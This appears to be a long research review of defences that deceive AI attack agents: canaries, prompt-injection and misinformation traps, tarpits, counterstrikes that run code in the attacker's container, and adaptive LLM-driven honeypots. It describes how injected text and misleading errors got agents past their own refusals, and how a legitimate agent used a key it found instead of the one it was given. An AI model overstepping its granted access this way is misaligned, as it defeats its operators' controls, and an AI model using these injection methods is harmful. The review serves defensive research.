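The long gaps between touching a canary and reaching an objective would probably shrink with canaries alone, because the other traps slowed the agents down. In the earlier trial with only standard canaries, 41 of 71 runs reached an objective within five minutes, about the time several of these models took to touch their first canary. The eight-minute warning may therefore already be out of date, although the two trials defined success differently. The fall from 58 of 60 successful runs to 11 of 59 also does not show the effect of canaries in particular, because Tracebit did not run this variant of ARTEX with canaries alone.

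Tracebit built the network, placed the bait and scored the runs. While developing the range, it found that agents sometimes recognised the imitation cloud, used footholds left over from earlier runs, or completed attacks that its scoring software missed. The missed attacks matter most for the detection figures, because they could also have raised no alert. Tracebit deserves credit for publishing these problems, but nobody without a product to sell appears to have run a comparable trial on frontier models.

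Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that agents trip the company's new decoy "100% of the time" on its internal test networks, but does not give the number of runs. Five detections in five runs would be compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, while 500 in 500 would put it above 99 per cent. The decoy is also very different from ordinary bait, because it greets the agent, offers help with its task and asks it questions.

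### How repeated contact adds up

Tracebit's agents triggered canaries placed beside the real routes, while Ghifiardi's agent passed the canaries in its network without triggering them. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a later trial on five of the same models, told agents to explore the whole account of about 300 resources and to do as much as they could short of destroying anything. Ghifiardi's agent had one goal and reached it in six calls. An agent that searches widely touches more resources, so it is more likely to hit a canary.

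As with repeated runs, the chance of at least one alert in k independent touches is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is the chance that a single touch hits a canary. If q is 5 per cent, the chance of an alert is 26 per cent after 6 touches, just over 50 per cent after 14 and about 87 per cent after 40. A sparse set of canaries is therefore enough to detect a thorough search. In one screenshot that Tracebit published, ARTEX had tested 248 of 349 assets. With that many touches, even a 1 per cent chance per touch would give a 92 per cent chance of an alert.

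Touches on a real network are not independent, and some kinds of dependence affect the chance of an alert much more than others. Never returning to the same resource has little effect. If 15 of 300 resources are canaries and an agent touches 40 different resources at random, the chance of an alert is 89 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if the touches were independent. A shared error or insight has a much larger effect. Suppose half of all agents recognise and avoid all of a company's canaries, while the other half hit one in 10 per cent of their touches. The average is still 5 per cent per touch, but the chance that a given agent raises an alert in 40 touches drops to 49 per cent. This could happen if the company made all its canaries from one template, because an agent that recognised one would recognise them all. *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI* (Cox, 2025) recommends using several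 kinds of deception, which should make such a complete failure less likely.

The formula also assumes that touches are random, but an agent with a goal does not choose at random. In Ghifiardi's first study, the agent's six calls had no real chance of hitting a decoy once the debugging page had supplied the key, and more decoys in the same places would not have changed that. A defender can respond by moving the bait or by leaving files on real systems that point to a canary, which Thinkst calls breadcrumbs. Breadcrumbs put the canary on the route of an agent that reads them, which may work better than adding canaries where the agent has no reason to go.

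### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

Cox states the premise behind canaries as "We put this resource here, no-one should have read it". In Ghifiardi's fourth study, a legitimate agent violated this premise. Several attacking agents and one legitimate agent, each with its own identity, used the records service at the same time. In the session with the 4-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but opened the debugging page anyway. It lost its access when it used the key it found there instead of the one in its prompt.

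Ghifiardi ran only four such sessions, so the result warns that legitimate agents may use the bait but can't show how often they do. One session used scripts instead of models, and its legitimate client worked normally throughout. In another, the time limit stopped every agent before much had happened, because six of them were sharing one computer. In a third, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Of the two model-driven legitimate agents known to have met the bait, one used it.

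In the last session, five attacking agents worked as a team, and the gateway cut off only three of them, between 39 and 59 seconds after they received the canary key. The other two kept their access. None of the five exported any records, but the canary probably had little to do with that, because all 90 of their export requests went to an address that did not exist.

Small chances of touching a trap add up for legitimate agents too. Suppose a company's own agents carry out 200 tasks a day, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of touching a canary, and one real intruder a year also touches one. The company would get about 365 false alerts a year and one true one. More than 99 per cent of the alerts would then be false, even if the canaries hardly ever raised false alarms among human employees.

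Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client* (2026) accepts that a customer's approved programming agents will eventually trip canaries and describes those alerts as noise. Tracebit says this is already happening. The company now lets customers register approved agents, steers those agents away from canaries, and labels each alert by whether an approved agent caused it. But an intruder can take over an approved agent by prompt injection, and the agent would keep its approved label. Tracebit's *How do I verify an AI agent hasn't been hijacked* (2026) recommends canaries for detecting such takeovers, so a customer who ignores alerts from approved agents could miss a hijacking.

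Tracebit also suggests that an intruder tends to list every stored secret, while an agent fixing a fault reads only the one it needs, so legitimate agents would rarely touch the traps. Ghifiardi's legitimate agent did not fit this pattern, because it went looking for secrets when it already had what it needed. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tests for this kind of overreach, and it has a scoring rule for agents that use a colleague's access token, found in a file, to finish an ordinary task. An agent that searches every credential store and prints the secrets without using them has not broken that particular rule.

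Canaries differ in whether reading a credential is enough to trigger an alert. Ghifiardi's canary raised the alarm only when somebody used the key, so an approved agent could read it without triggering the alarm. The decoy secrets in Tracebit's *Context Bombs* trial raise an alert as soon as anyone reads them, which gives earlier warning of an intruder but will also flag every approved agent that explores too widely. Ghifiardi advises companies that serve AI clients to treat contact with either kind as strong but inconclusive evidence, and to respond with something easy to undo, such as the gateway's 15-minute block on a single client.

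## Can defenders exploit the weaknesses of language models?

A canary raises an alert but doesn't stop the agent. More ambitious traps try to change what the agent does next, so that it wastes time, gives up or even runs the defender's code on the attacker's own machine. This work began with two academic papers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced a system called Mantis, and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) tested 15 trapping techniques. Security companies have since tried similar traps on much stronger models.

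### What the traps rely on

Agents tend to believe the text their tools return. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that a false statement influenced an agent's later steps even when it appeared in an odd place, such as a note about security updates inside a web page. In some cases, a line stating that a machine had no weaknesses was enough to make the agent report none.

Models also lose track of important facts among many unimportant ones. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this on PentestGPT, an AI tool for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They gave it a to-do list with one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials, and then added useless tasks. The agent always chose the right task at first, but only about 20 per cent of the time after about 60 additions. The models could still easily read the whole list at once,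 so a larger memory would not have solved the problem.

Agents are drawn to what looks like progress. Pasquini and colleagues found that an agent was easier to steer just after it had broken into a decoy. They also found that text presenting the next step as the last one needed for success worked better than a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions.

Agents are also slow to abandon a lead. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues nested 250 folders with enticing names, and in 20 trials PentestGPT consistently reached the innermost folder. When files referred to one another in a circle, GPT-4o noticed the loop but followed it again to "double check". In one test it began to invent hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight.

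Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expect these weaknesses to last because they come from the way language models work. That is plausible for agents' trust in the text their tools return, since an agent can't act without believing some of it. It is less convincing for agents' reluctance to drop a lead, because an attacker can write a harness that stops any agent that keeps repeating itself. The researchers also assumed in their tests that no human would step in during a run.

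### Instructions and false facts

Some traps contain instructions, which makes them prompt injections used for defence. They work only if the model follows instructions it finds on somebody else's machine. Others contain only false information, such as a log entry with the wrong version number, or a laborious task, such as a file that takes hours to decrypt. With these, the agent still follows its user's orders but carries them out badly.

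The boundary is not sharp. A fake memo that asks a colleague to run a program contains an instruction, but Ayzenshteyn and colleagues count it as misinformation because it doesn't address the model. They also tried text that triggers a model's safety training so that the model refuses to continue, and Tracebit's first "Context Bombs" worked the same way. Such text doesn't have to contain an instruction or a false claim.

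Mantis runs decoy services beside the real ones on a server whose weaknesses the owner does not know. When a visitor breaks into a decoy, Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's reply, in a form that a person would not normally see. Waiting for the break-in spares innocent visitors and reaches the agent when it is most committed to the attack. The instruction either sends the agent to search an endless set of fake folders, which Mantis creates as the agent moves through them (the "tarpit"), or gets it to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine (the "counterstrike").

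Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on practice machines against the three attack agents whose code was then public, adapting the agents where necessary. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models. The researchers counted a defence as successful only if both the attack failed and the sabotage worked, and they report a success rate of over 95 per cent. They saw no agent back out of the tarpit after entering it.

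Developers now train models to resist prompt injection, a serious problem for this kind of defence. Signs of it appeared within a year. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added standard injection phrases to their traps, a few worked better, but most worked less well because the model or its provider's filters detected the manipulation.

The newest evidence comes from NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, which tested decoys against the attack framework ARTEX in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), NebuSec planted eight prompt injections, and the agent downloaded seven and carried out none. NebuSec's injections may have been less cleverly worded than Mantis's, and with only eight attempts the true success rate could be as high as 32 per cent, though that is still far below 95 per cent.

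Traps that contain no instructions avoid this objection. A developer can train a model not to follow instructions on a web page, but the model still has to use the page as evidence and must judge whether that evidence is true. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues predicted in 2025 that misinformation would outlast injection as a defence, and 11 of their 15 techniques rely on misinformation. NebuSec's other results, described below, fit that prediction.

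### Eleven practice machines

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues first tested most of their techniques one at a time. They wrote 249 pieces of trap text, put each into 17 kinds of material that an intruder might read, such as log files and web pages, and showed the resulting 4,233 texts to three attack agents. The traps worked 55 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model. However, a misinformation trap counted as working if the false fact, such as a wrong version number, entered the agent's summary of what it had learned, even if it had not yet hindered the agent.

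Their second test is more informative because it followed whole attacks. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each of 11 practice machines three times without traps and three times with ten traps planted. The abstract reports a "100% success rate" for the defence. The agent found a way in on 19 of the 33 runs without traps and on none of the 33 with them.

The agent failed on three of the machines even without traps, so those three can't show whether the traps had an effect. It broke into each of the other eight at least once without traps and never with them. If the traps had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The traps clearly stopped this agent, but it was not a strong one. It failed on all the hard machines even without traps, and many of its failures were simple errors in its commands.

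An attacker who has read the paper might do better. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o various kinds of help on a set of texts, half of which contained traps.

| Help for the agent | Traps it flagged | Harmless texts it flagged | Traps that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84% |
| Relevant passages from the paper | 6% | 9% | 78% |
| Similar examples of traps | 11% | 8% | 74% |
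| A prompt describing the defences | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| Extra training on examples | 82% | 49% | 11% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 82% | 25% | 14% |

The prompt describing the defences is not a complete answer, because the agent then also rejected 94 per cent of harmless texts. It classified 52 per cent of the texts correctly, which is about the same as chance. The prompt had made the agent more suspicious but hardly any better at telling true from false. Horizon3's questionnaire showed a similar weakness in the opposite direction, since those models marked bait for attack about as often as real weaknesses.

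The majority vote was the best compromise. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that an agent using it would still have a 78 per cent chance of falling for at least one of ten traps. This assumes that each trap works 14.19 per cent of the time, independently of the others. But falling for one trap need not end an attack. A false version number might delay the agent by a few minutes, while a convincing statement that a machine is secure might make it leave for good. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which may be better at telling traps from harmless text.

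### How much do the traps cost an attacker?

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* (October 2026) reports the largest test on recent models. Tracebit now uses the name "Context Bombs" for any trap meant to shape an agent's decisions through what the agent discovers. The baseline was the runs with standard canaries alone, in which almost every agent reached an objective. Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap, first one at a time and then all together, without changing the real weaknesses.

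Several of the traps create work for the agent. One draws it into cracking several stages of encryption, and another offers a slow recovery service that makes it wait and retry. In one run, GLM-5.3 went through 825 pages from a decoy service that returned the same six fragments, although it recognised that the pages were effectively endless. Another trap, Grandstanding, is designed to persuade the agent to reveal its access and intentions.

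One trap is a fake security report that labels real targets as canaries. With only this trap added, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in fewer of their runs, and some agents stopped early and left exploitable targets alone. The red team in Ferguson-Walter's pilot also mistook real machines for decoys. However, GPT-6 Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report present, possibly because the report still listed real targets.

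Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports a fall in attack success of up to 91 per cent and a 23-fold rise in the cost of a successful attack. Tracebit measures success in more than one way. The share of runs that reached at least one objective fell by 81 per cent with all nine traps in place, so the 91 per cent must come from another measure or from some of the models. It most likely comes from the average number of objectives completed per run, which Tracebit also reports for all nine traps together.

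The 23-fold figure corresponds to the rise in Tracebit's measure of model spending per objective, again with all nine traps. Tracebit divides all spending on the model, including on failed runs, by the number of objectives reached. It leaves out GPT-5.6 Cyber because two of its runs had incomplete cost records. This ratio can rise steeply without any run becoming much more expensive. If objectives per run fell by 91 per cent for the other six models too, that alone would multiply the cost per objective by 1/0.09, or about 11. Spending per run would then have roughly doubled, a much smaller burden than a 23-fold rise suggests.

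Both headline figures come from the strongest arrangement Tracebit tested, so a company that installs only one or two of the traps should expect a smaller effect. The effect also depends on the attacker. For GPT-6 Astra, the nine traps cut completed objectives by more than half and made runs last nearly nine times as long. Some of that extra time came after the agent had already reached an objective, so it did not protect that target. In Tracebit's later trial, the same model running inside ARTEX completed no objectives in ten runs against the nine traps. Changing the harness may therefore matter as much as changing the traps.

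Tracebit has a commercial interest, but it used a proper baseline with the same weaknesses and canaries, which many vendors don't do. The two academic projects also found that such traps worked on older models. But the measured size of the effect on current models depends almost entirely on Tracebit's own network and scoring, so a figure such as 91 per cent still needs an independent test.

The traps have remained useful as models have become more skilful. In Tracebit's tests of 26 models, early releases rarely gained higher privileges, but several newer ones did so routinely. The October trial included some of these newer models, and the traps still greatly reduced what the models achieved as a group.

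### Running code inside the attacker's agent

NebuSec went further than slowing an agent down and built seven decoy web services, called ArtexPot, to attack ARTEX. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes the test, which used an unmodified copy of ARTEX in a fresh container (a compartment that separates a program from the rest of the computer) for each run. ARTEX ran against each of the first six decoys three times with each of two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6. In 33 of the 36 runs, the agent ran NebuSec's code inside its own container, usually in under three minutes and once in 27 seconds. NebuSec counted a run as successful only if it could then use newly written code to complete four more tasks in the container.

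NebuSec used the lessons of those runs to build a seventh decoy, which succeeded in 8 of 8. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the success rate of the first six is 78 to 97 per cent, which accounts only for chance variation among similar runs. NebuSec chose the scenarios and gave the two models different tasks, so the results do not show how many agents such decoys would catch on the internet or which model is easier to catch.

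Only three of the seven decoys exploited poor judgement by the model. In those cases, NebuSec says, the agent recognised the risk but ran the code anyway because the potential gain was high. This resembles the recognition-action gap in the questionnaire, but with real consequences. The other four exploited software or files that the agent handled routinely, and a human tester with the same habits could have fallen for them too.

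Running suspicious code can also be a reasonable risk if the container holds nothing of value. But according to David, the version of ARTEX that NebuSec tested kept the operator's key for the language model, the database credentials and the key that secures the control panel in the same container where the agents ran all their commands. Everything in it ran with full administrator rights and open access to the internet. A better model might have refused to run the code, but a better harness would have made running it far less harmful.

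The Danish consultancy Baldur Security independently got a similar result with the model GLM-5.3, described in *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026). According to The Hacker News, the agent first refused to run a program from the decoy, correctly judging it unsafe, but ran it after misleading error messages made the request look like ordinary troubleshooting. Baldur documented only one run, which is weak evidence of how often a refusal would hold. But the two companies used different models and different tricks, and they published on the same day without citing each other, so the weakness is less likely to be an artefact of NebuSec's set-up. NebuSec has also released its code, so others can check its result. Neither company showed that it could escape the container and reach the host computer.

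### Protecting an authorised tester

Companies that use AI agents to test networks with permission face the same danger. Their agents may meet a trap left by an earlier intruder, or by a client's security team that did not know about the test. In *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli tried to hack ten popular AI testing tools from the position of a hostile target and found design flaws that the tools shared.

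Pasquini and Bazyli recommend assuming that the target will eventually take over the part of the agent that runs commands, which they call the worker. The planning part, with its memory and keys, should run where the worker cannot reach it. The operator should wipe the worker between tests, so that code from one client's network cannot survive into the next client's test, and should treat all the worker's output as potentially hostile. A person should approve anything that passes from the worker into the agent's long-term memory. David likewise recommends a disposable sandbox for each task, with no secrets inside and restricted network access.

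Limits on which systems an agent may access should not depend on the model's judgement either. Joensen points out that one company's old web address may now lead to another company's server. An agent told to test everything under the first company's name could attack the second company's server. In Baldur's tests, ARTEX was quick to consider companies that looked like the target but were outside the permitted scope. Pasquini and Bazyli would put the check in a separate program that blocks all traffic except to approved addresses. ARTEX had no such protection. A code review by Café Security Research, reported by The Hacker News, found that ARTEX applied its scope limits to its own records but not to the commands its agents ran.

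### Striking back

Unlike a tarpit, which stays on the defender's own server, a counterstrike runs code on someone else's machine, and NebuSec warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. The company describes ArtexPot as a tool for research and demonstration. It designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and then disconnect, which is milder than taking control but still means running code on a stranger's system. Guy Amir, chief executive of Vision Security, raised the same legal concern in 葉's article *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者* (2026). For this reason, Pasquini and colleagues kept their counterstrikes inside isolated test environments.

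The difficulty of attributing an attack makes the problem worse. Mantis waits until a visitor has broken into a decoy, and Pasquini and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer malicious intent from that. But the break-in does not show who owns the machine the visitor is using. If an intruder is working from a hospital's hijacked server, a counterstrike would hit the hospital. The visitor may also be an authorised tester's agent that has followed an old address to the wrong company, as Joensen describes, and it would break into the decoy just as a criminal's agent would.

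Publishing such traps also gives attackers a chance to repair their tools. In 葉's article, NebuSec's spokesperson answered this concern by saying that secrecy is not a lasting defence. That is fair, but the repair is not difficult. Criminals can follow the advice for authorised testers and keep their secrets out of the container, and Pasquini and colleagues conceded in 2024 that a well-isolated agent would greatly limit what a counterstrike could achieve. Isolation does much less against false facts and pointless work, because those traps work through the text the agent has to read.

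## Can a decoy that adapts hold an agent's attention?

False facts and pointless work delay an agent only while it engages with them, and defenders usually write them before the attack begins. Such a fixed decoy has a limited set of answers and does not adjust to what the agent has already done. The longer the agent works on it, the more likely its answers are to conflict, and an agent that checks for consistency will then leave. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) found that an agent with such checks cut its average spending on each fixed honeypot from $0.50 to $0.04.

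Many fixed decoys don't hold an agent even that long. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 fixed items in 15 vulnerable web applications and had four models attack each application three times. At least one attack succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application, both with and without the items. Eight items drew no reaction that the researchers could attribute to them, and the other five each used up one or two of an agent's actions. Agents mostly ignored items unrelated to their current line of attack, or dropped them after a quick check led nowhere. The researchers had adapted these items from Mantis and the work of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, so the originals might do better. Tracebit's traps, which were also planted in advance, did hinder recent models.

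An adaptive decoy records the agent's requests and its own answers, and keeps each new answer consistent with that record. If an agent adds a customer to a fake shop, that customer appears in the shop's later listings. Language models make this practical because they can write plausible answers to requests nobody foresaw, and the defender doesn't have to give the intruder a real computer to abuse.

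### Honeypots run by language models

Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) tested such decoys on a fairly large scale in *Honeyval*. Their honeypots imitate 16 small web applications, including a shopping cart, a forum and a login service. They give the agent a goal, such as deleting a table from the application's database, but the agent can't achieve it because the honeypot has no database. In the prompt, they warn the agent that the application may be a honeypot and tell it to stop if it detects one. The agent may also give up if it decides the application is secure.

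Five inexpensive models ran the honeypots in turn. The attackers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and two models in a simple harness that the researchers wrote. For comparison, they also wrote rule-based honeypots with simple prepared responses. They ran every combination five times.

| Agent | Requests to rule-based honeypots (mean) | Requests to model-driven honeypots (mean) | Share of model-driven honeypots it recognised |
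|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, simple harness | 12.1 | 70.5 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simple harness | 19.4 | 62.6 | 11% |
| Gemini CLI | 51.4 | 85.3 | 49% |
| Claude Code | 39.9 | 95.7 | 15% |
| All | 30.7 | 78.5 | 24% |

Agents recognised the honeypot less than 40 per cent of the time in 16 of the 20 pairings of agent and honeypot model. All four exceptions involved Gemini CLI, which was poor at telling honeypots from real applications. In a follow-up test with one of the honeypot models, it flagged 33 per cent of the honeypots and 26 per cent of the real applications. The agents were otherwise competent, breaking into deliberately vulnerable real versions of the same applications in 59 to 99 per cent of runs. On average, the agents' models cost about three and a half times as much to run as the honeypots' models, although the cheapest agent usually cost less than the honeypot it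 was attacking.

The comparison with rule-based honeypots doesn't isolate the effect of remembering the conversation, because the new honeypots also use a model to write their answers. A variant comes closer to isolating it by using a second model to judge whether each request depended on earlier ones. If it found no dependence, the honeypot answered without its history. With this change, Gemini CLI's recognition rate rose from 38 to 66 per cent with one honeypot model and from 50 to 82 per cent with another. The variant also failed many more tests of ordinary application functions, which is consistent with the judge often discarding relevant history. When agents explained why they had flagged a honeypot, they commonly cited answers that conflicted with earlier requests.

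### What the length of a visit measures

Researchers commonly judge a honeypot by how long intruders stay, because longer visits reveal more of their methods. Bridges and colleagues describe a three-week deployment on the internet. Visitors who did more than scan gave an average of 2.96 commands to Cowrie, a widely used honeypot with fixed files and scripted responses, and 5.83 to the best model-driven version. The ratio is similar to Honeyval's, although the visits were far shorter than Honeyval's.

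Visits can also grow longer when a decoy is less convincing. The forgetful honeypots that Gemini CLI recognised so often also kept it the longest, for 110 and 130 requests, compared with about 82 for the versions that kept their full history. Perhaps the agent used the extra requests to make sense of contradictory answers. In another test, Vero and colleagues told the honeypots to convince attackers that the application was secure. Visits grew from 78.5 to 101.9 requests on average, but recognition rose from 24 to 45 per cent. Telling the honeypots to try prompt injection was worse on both counts, with 49.1 requests and 50 per cent recognition. Requests are also an uneven unit, because an agent can write one script that sends dozens of them quickly and cheaply.

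Honeyval's main limitation is that it puts no real target within the agent's reach. It can show that an agent spent longer on a decoy, but not whether the agent then failed to reach something valuable, such as a customer database, which is what a defender wants to know.

*Perry* reports that one arrangement of decoys slowed a scripted copy of the 2017 Equifax intruders by 49 per cent, but slowed an attacker that already knew the network's layout by only about 2.5 per cent. Fixed decoys delayed many of the scripted attackers without stopping them. Defences that also restored any machine seen touching a decoy, which removed the attacker from it, stopped many of the same attackers. The one language-model attacker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of ten with fixed ones. Because it rarely succeeded even without decoys, ten failures in a row could well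 be chance, so this is only weak evidence that fixed decoys stopped it.

### Decoys beside a reachable target

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) did include a real target. Its web application has one page with a genuine weakness and a separate decoy page that ordinary users have no reason to visit. A language model writes the decoy's responses to fit the application and the agent's earlier requests. If the agent persists, the decoy shows stronger signs of a weakness and eventually requests the agent's own API key, the credential for accessing its language model.

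The researchers compared AgentTrap with a fixed decoy and with a simpler version that always asks for the key after three interactions. They tested eight publicly available attack agents, each with two models, and ran every combination three times, for 48 runs per defence. Most of the fall in attack success mentioned earlier, from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent, came from two agents, CAI and pentestagent.

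| Runs that reached the real target | No defence | Fixed decoy | Key request after three interactions | AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI and pentestagent | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| The other six agents | 35 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| All eight | 46 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

Even for those two agents, the effect depended largely on the model. Their successes in six runs fell from five to none with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but only from six to five with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three of the other agents also ran on V4-Flash, and they reached the real target every time. AgentTrap worked well against one model in two harnesses and made little difference elsewhere. If all the runs were independent, a drop from 46 to 38 successful attacks would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But runs of the same agent with the same model tend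 to turn out alike, so the evidence is weaker than that. AgentTrap allowed fewer successful attacks than the fixed decoy, 38 against 44, but that difference could easily be chance.

AgentTrap obtained a key in nine of the 48 runs, again only from CAI and pentestagent. Wang, Yu and Sun used the logs to identify two reasons the other agents resisted. In AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT, which all ran on Claude models, the model recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Strix's harness keeps the key out of reach of the attack tools, much as Pasquini and Bazyli recommend, so the model could not have given it away even if the decoy had deceived it. CAI gave up its key in five of six runs, even though its model was instructed to check the target's answers for malicious content.

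These two protections explain why agents kept their keys, which is a different matter from whether they reached the target. In at least two of the nine runs that gave up a key, the agent also reached the real target. (The minimum follows from the counts for V4-Pro. CAI gave up its key in two of three runs and succeeded in two of three, while pentestagent gave up one key and succeeded in all three.)

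The fixed decoy often used more of the agents' time and model tokens than AgentTrap did. A defender who judged by engagement alone would have preferred the fixed decoy, even though 44 of the 48 attacks against it succeeded.

AgentSnare also leaves the real target reachable, but its decoy is an entire imitation computer. Software in front of the website adds pointers to this computer and otherwise passes requests to the real application unchanged. When the agent opens a file or database table that does not exist yet, a small language model writes one to suit what the agent has been doing. A separate, conventional program rejects the new material if it contradicts a ledger of everything the decoy has already revealed. Otherwise, the program stores the material and uses it to answer later requests without the model.

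Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks. For each move by a simulated attacker, a larger model proposed three possible answers, and the simulator sampled four likely next moves for each answer. The researchers kept the answer that most often led the attacker to stay in the decoy. This produced 24,807 examples.

The evaluation of AgentSnare used three measures besides successful attacks. Delay is the share of tool calls in a run that are aimed at the decoy. Divert is the same share, counted only after the agent first enters the decoy. Defuse is the share of the agent's reports of success that rest on evidence from the decoy. The evaluation compared AgentSnare with Cowrie and with HoneyLLMd, a model-driven honeypot that adapts its answers to the stage of the attack. All three used the same pointers.

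| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Pairings with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed items | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

The zero success rate against the defence is impressive, but 31 of the 60 pairings had no successful attack even without it. For the other 29, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0 to 11.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 account for 24 of those 29 pairings, so the result is weak evidence about the other two attackers, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3.

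Each agent had 200 tool calls and spent roughly half of them on places other than the decoy. Lost calls alone probably don't explain the failures, because HoneyLLMd took up only 28 per cent of calls and still more than halved the number of successful pairings. The false successes may have mattered more, since an agent that treats its task as complete has less reason to keep attacking the real site. A run with no decoy and a budget of 100 calls would help separate these explanations. If halving the budget barely changed how often agents broke in, the decoy must be doing more than using up their calls.

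The direct evidence that memory helps is modest here too. A further test on the 15 applications used a different attacker and had the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna write the answers. Attacks succeeded on one application with the ledger and its software, on four without them, and on six with no defence at all. The difference between one and four could be chance, though it is in the same direction as Honeyval's result. No attack succeeded against the small model with its training and the ledger, as before, while three succeeded against the same model without that training.

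Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried AgentSnare against Rouxii, the agent that Cordeiro and colleagues built to look for deception. Rouxii, running on GPT-5.4, broke into three of the 15 applications when they had no defence, one when HoneyLLMd defended them and none when AgentSnare did. Three break-ins are too few to show much about protection. Rouxii spent about as large a share of its calls on the decoy as the ordinary GPT-5.4 agent did (39.6 per cent against 37.7), but a smaller share of its success reports rested on decoy evidence (77.6 per cent against 96.5). Looking for deception seems to have improved Rouxii's reports but not to have helped it leave the decoy sooner.

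### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentTrap and AgentSnare both depend on the agent choosing the decoy. Roh and colleagues remove that choice with the router described earlier, which moves a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the website that has its own storage and a fake secret. Before any attack, one instance of Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's code and lists up to ten parts that an intruder might attack, and a second instance designs decoys to suit. This preparation costs about two dollars per application. The router is fixed code that classifies each visitor as normal, suspect or confirmed and never moves anyone back.

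ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 other applications not used in the design, it broke into 15 without the defence and none with it. Its attacks still worked on the copy in about half of the defended runs, so it was often able to break in but attacked the wrong website.

The real site is exposed until the router confirms that a visitor is an attacker. Confirming ARTEX took a median of six requests and 27 seconds on the first set of applications, and five requests and 20 seconds on the second. In two of the 51 valid runs, attack requests reached the real site before confirmation, but they did no damage. The planning model listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the first set. When it missed a weakness that ARTEX could exploit, the router still detected ARTEX because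 it first touched a decoy or attacked another listed part. An agent that went straight to the unlisted weakness might have exploited it on the real site.

Roh and colleagues also tested a second configuration, in which a model read the attacker's recent requests and added new decoys to the copy during the attack, and the router had stricter rules. The changes made no statistically significant difference. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised one real site in 40 instead of five, and ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine in 17 of 51 tasks instead of 10. The model cost nearly two dollars per attack. It started only once the agent was on the copy, so it had little chance to protect the real site. Adaptation probably matters more in a system like AgentSnare, where the agent can leave at any time.

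The study did not compare the copy with blocking a confirmed attacker, which might have protected the real site just as well. If so, the copy's advantage would be that the defender can watch the attack continue and the attacker may steal only worthless data. The tests also gave the attacker its own entrance to the site, so the router could always identify its requests. On a public website, an attacker who changed address would be treated as a normal visitor again. A customer mistakenly confirmed as an attacker would be stuck on the fake site. This never happened in 117 runs with an automated visitor standing in for customers, but that visitor only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything.

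### Did the agent fail or only take longer?

| System | Could the agent reach the real target? | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeyval | No real target in the test | – | Spent longer; protection not tested |
| AgentTrap | Yes, throughout | 46 of 48; 38 of 48 | Usually reached the target |
| AgentSnare | Yes, throughout | 29 of 60; 0 of 60 | Failed within 200 calls, in three attempts |
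| Router and copy, Claude Opus 4.8 | Until confirmation | 26 of 40; 5 of 40 | Usually failed |
| Router and copy, ARTEX | Until confirmation | 35 of 60; 0 of 60 | Failed, though its attacks often worked on the copy |

The success rates in these rows are not directly comparable. The tests of AgentSnare and the router both used applications from CVE-Bench, a public collection. But AgentSnare's tests used 15 of them and allowed three attempts, while Roh and colleagues tested the router on all 40, added 20 of their own and counted one attempt at each. Nobody has yet tested the two defences against the same attacker.

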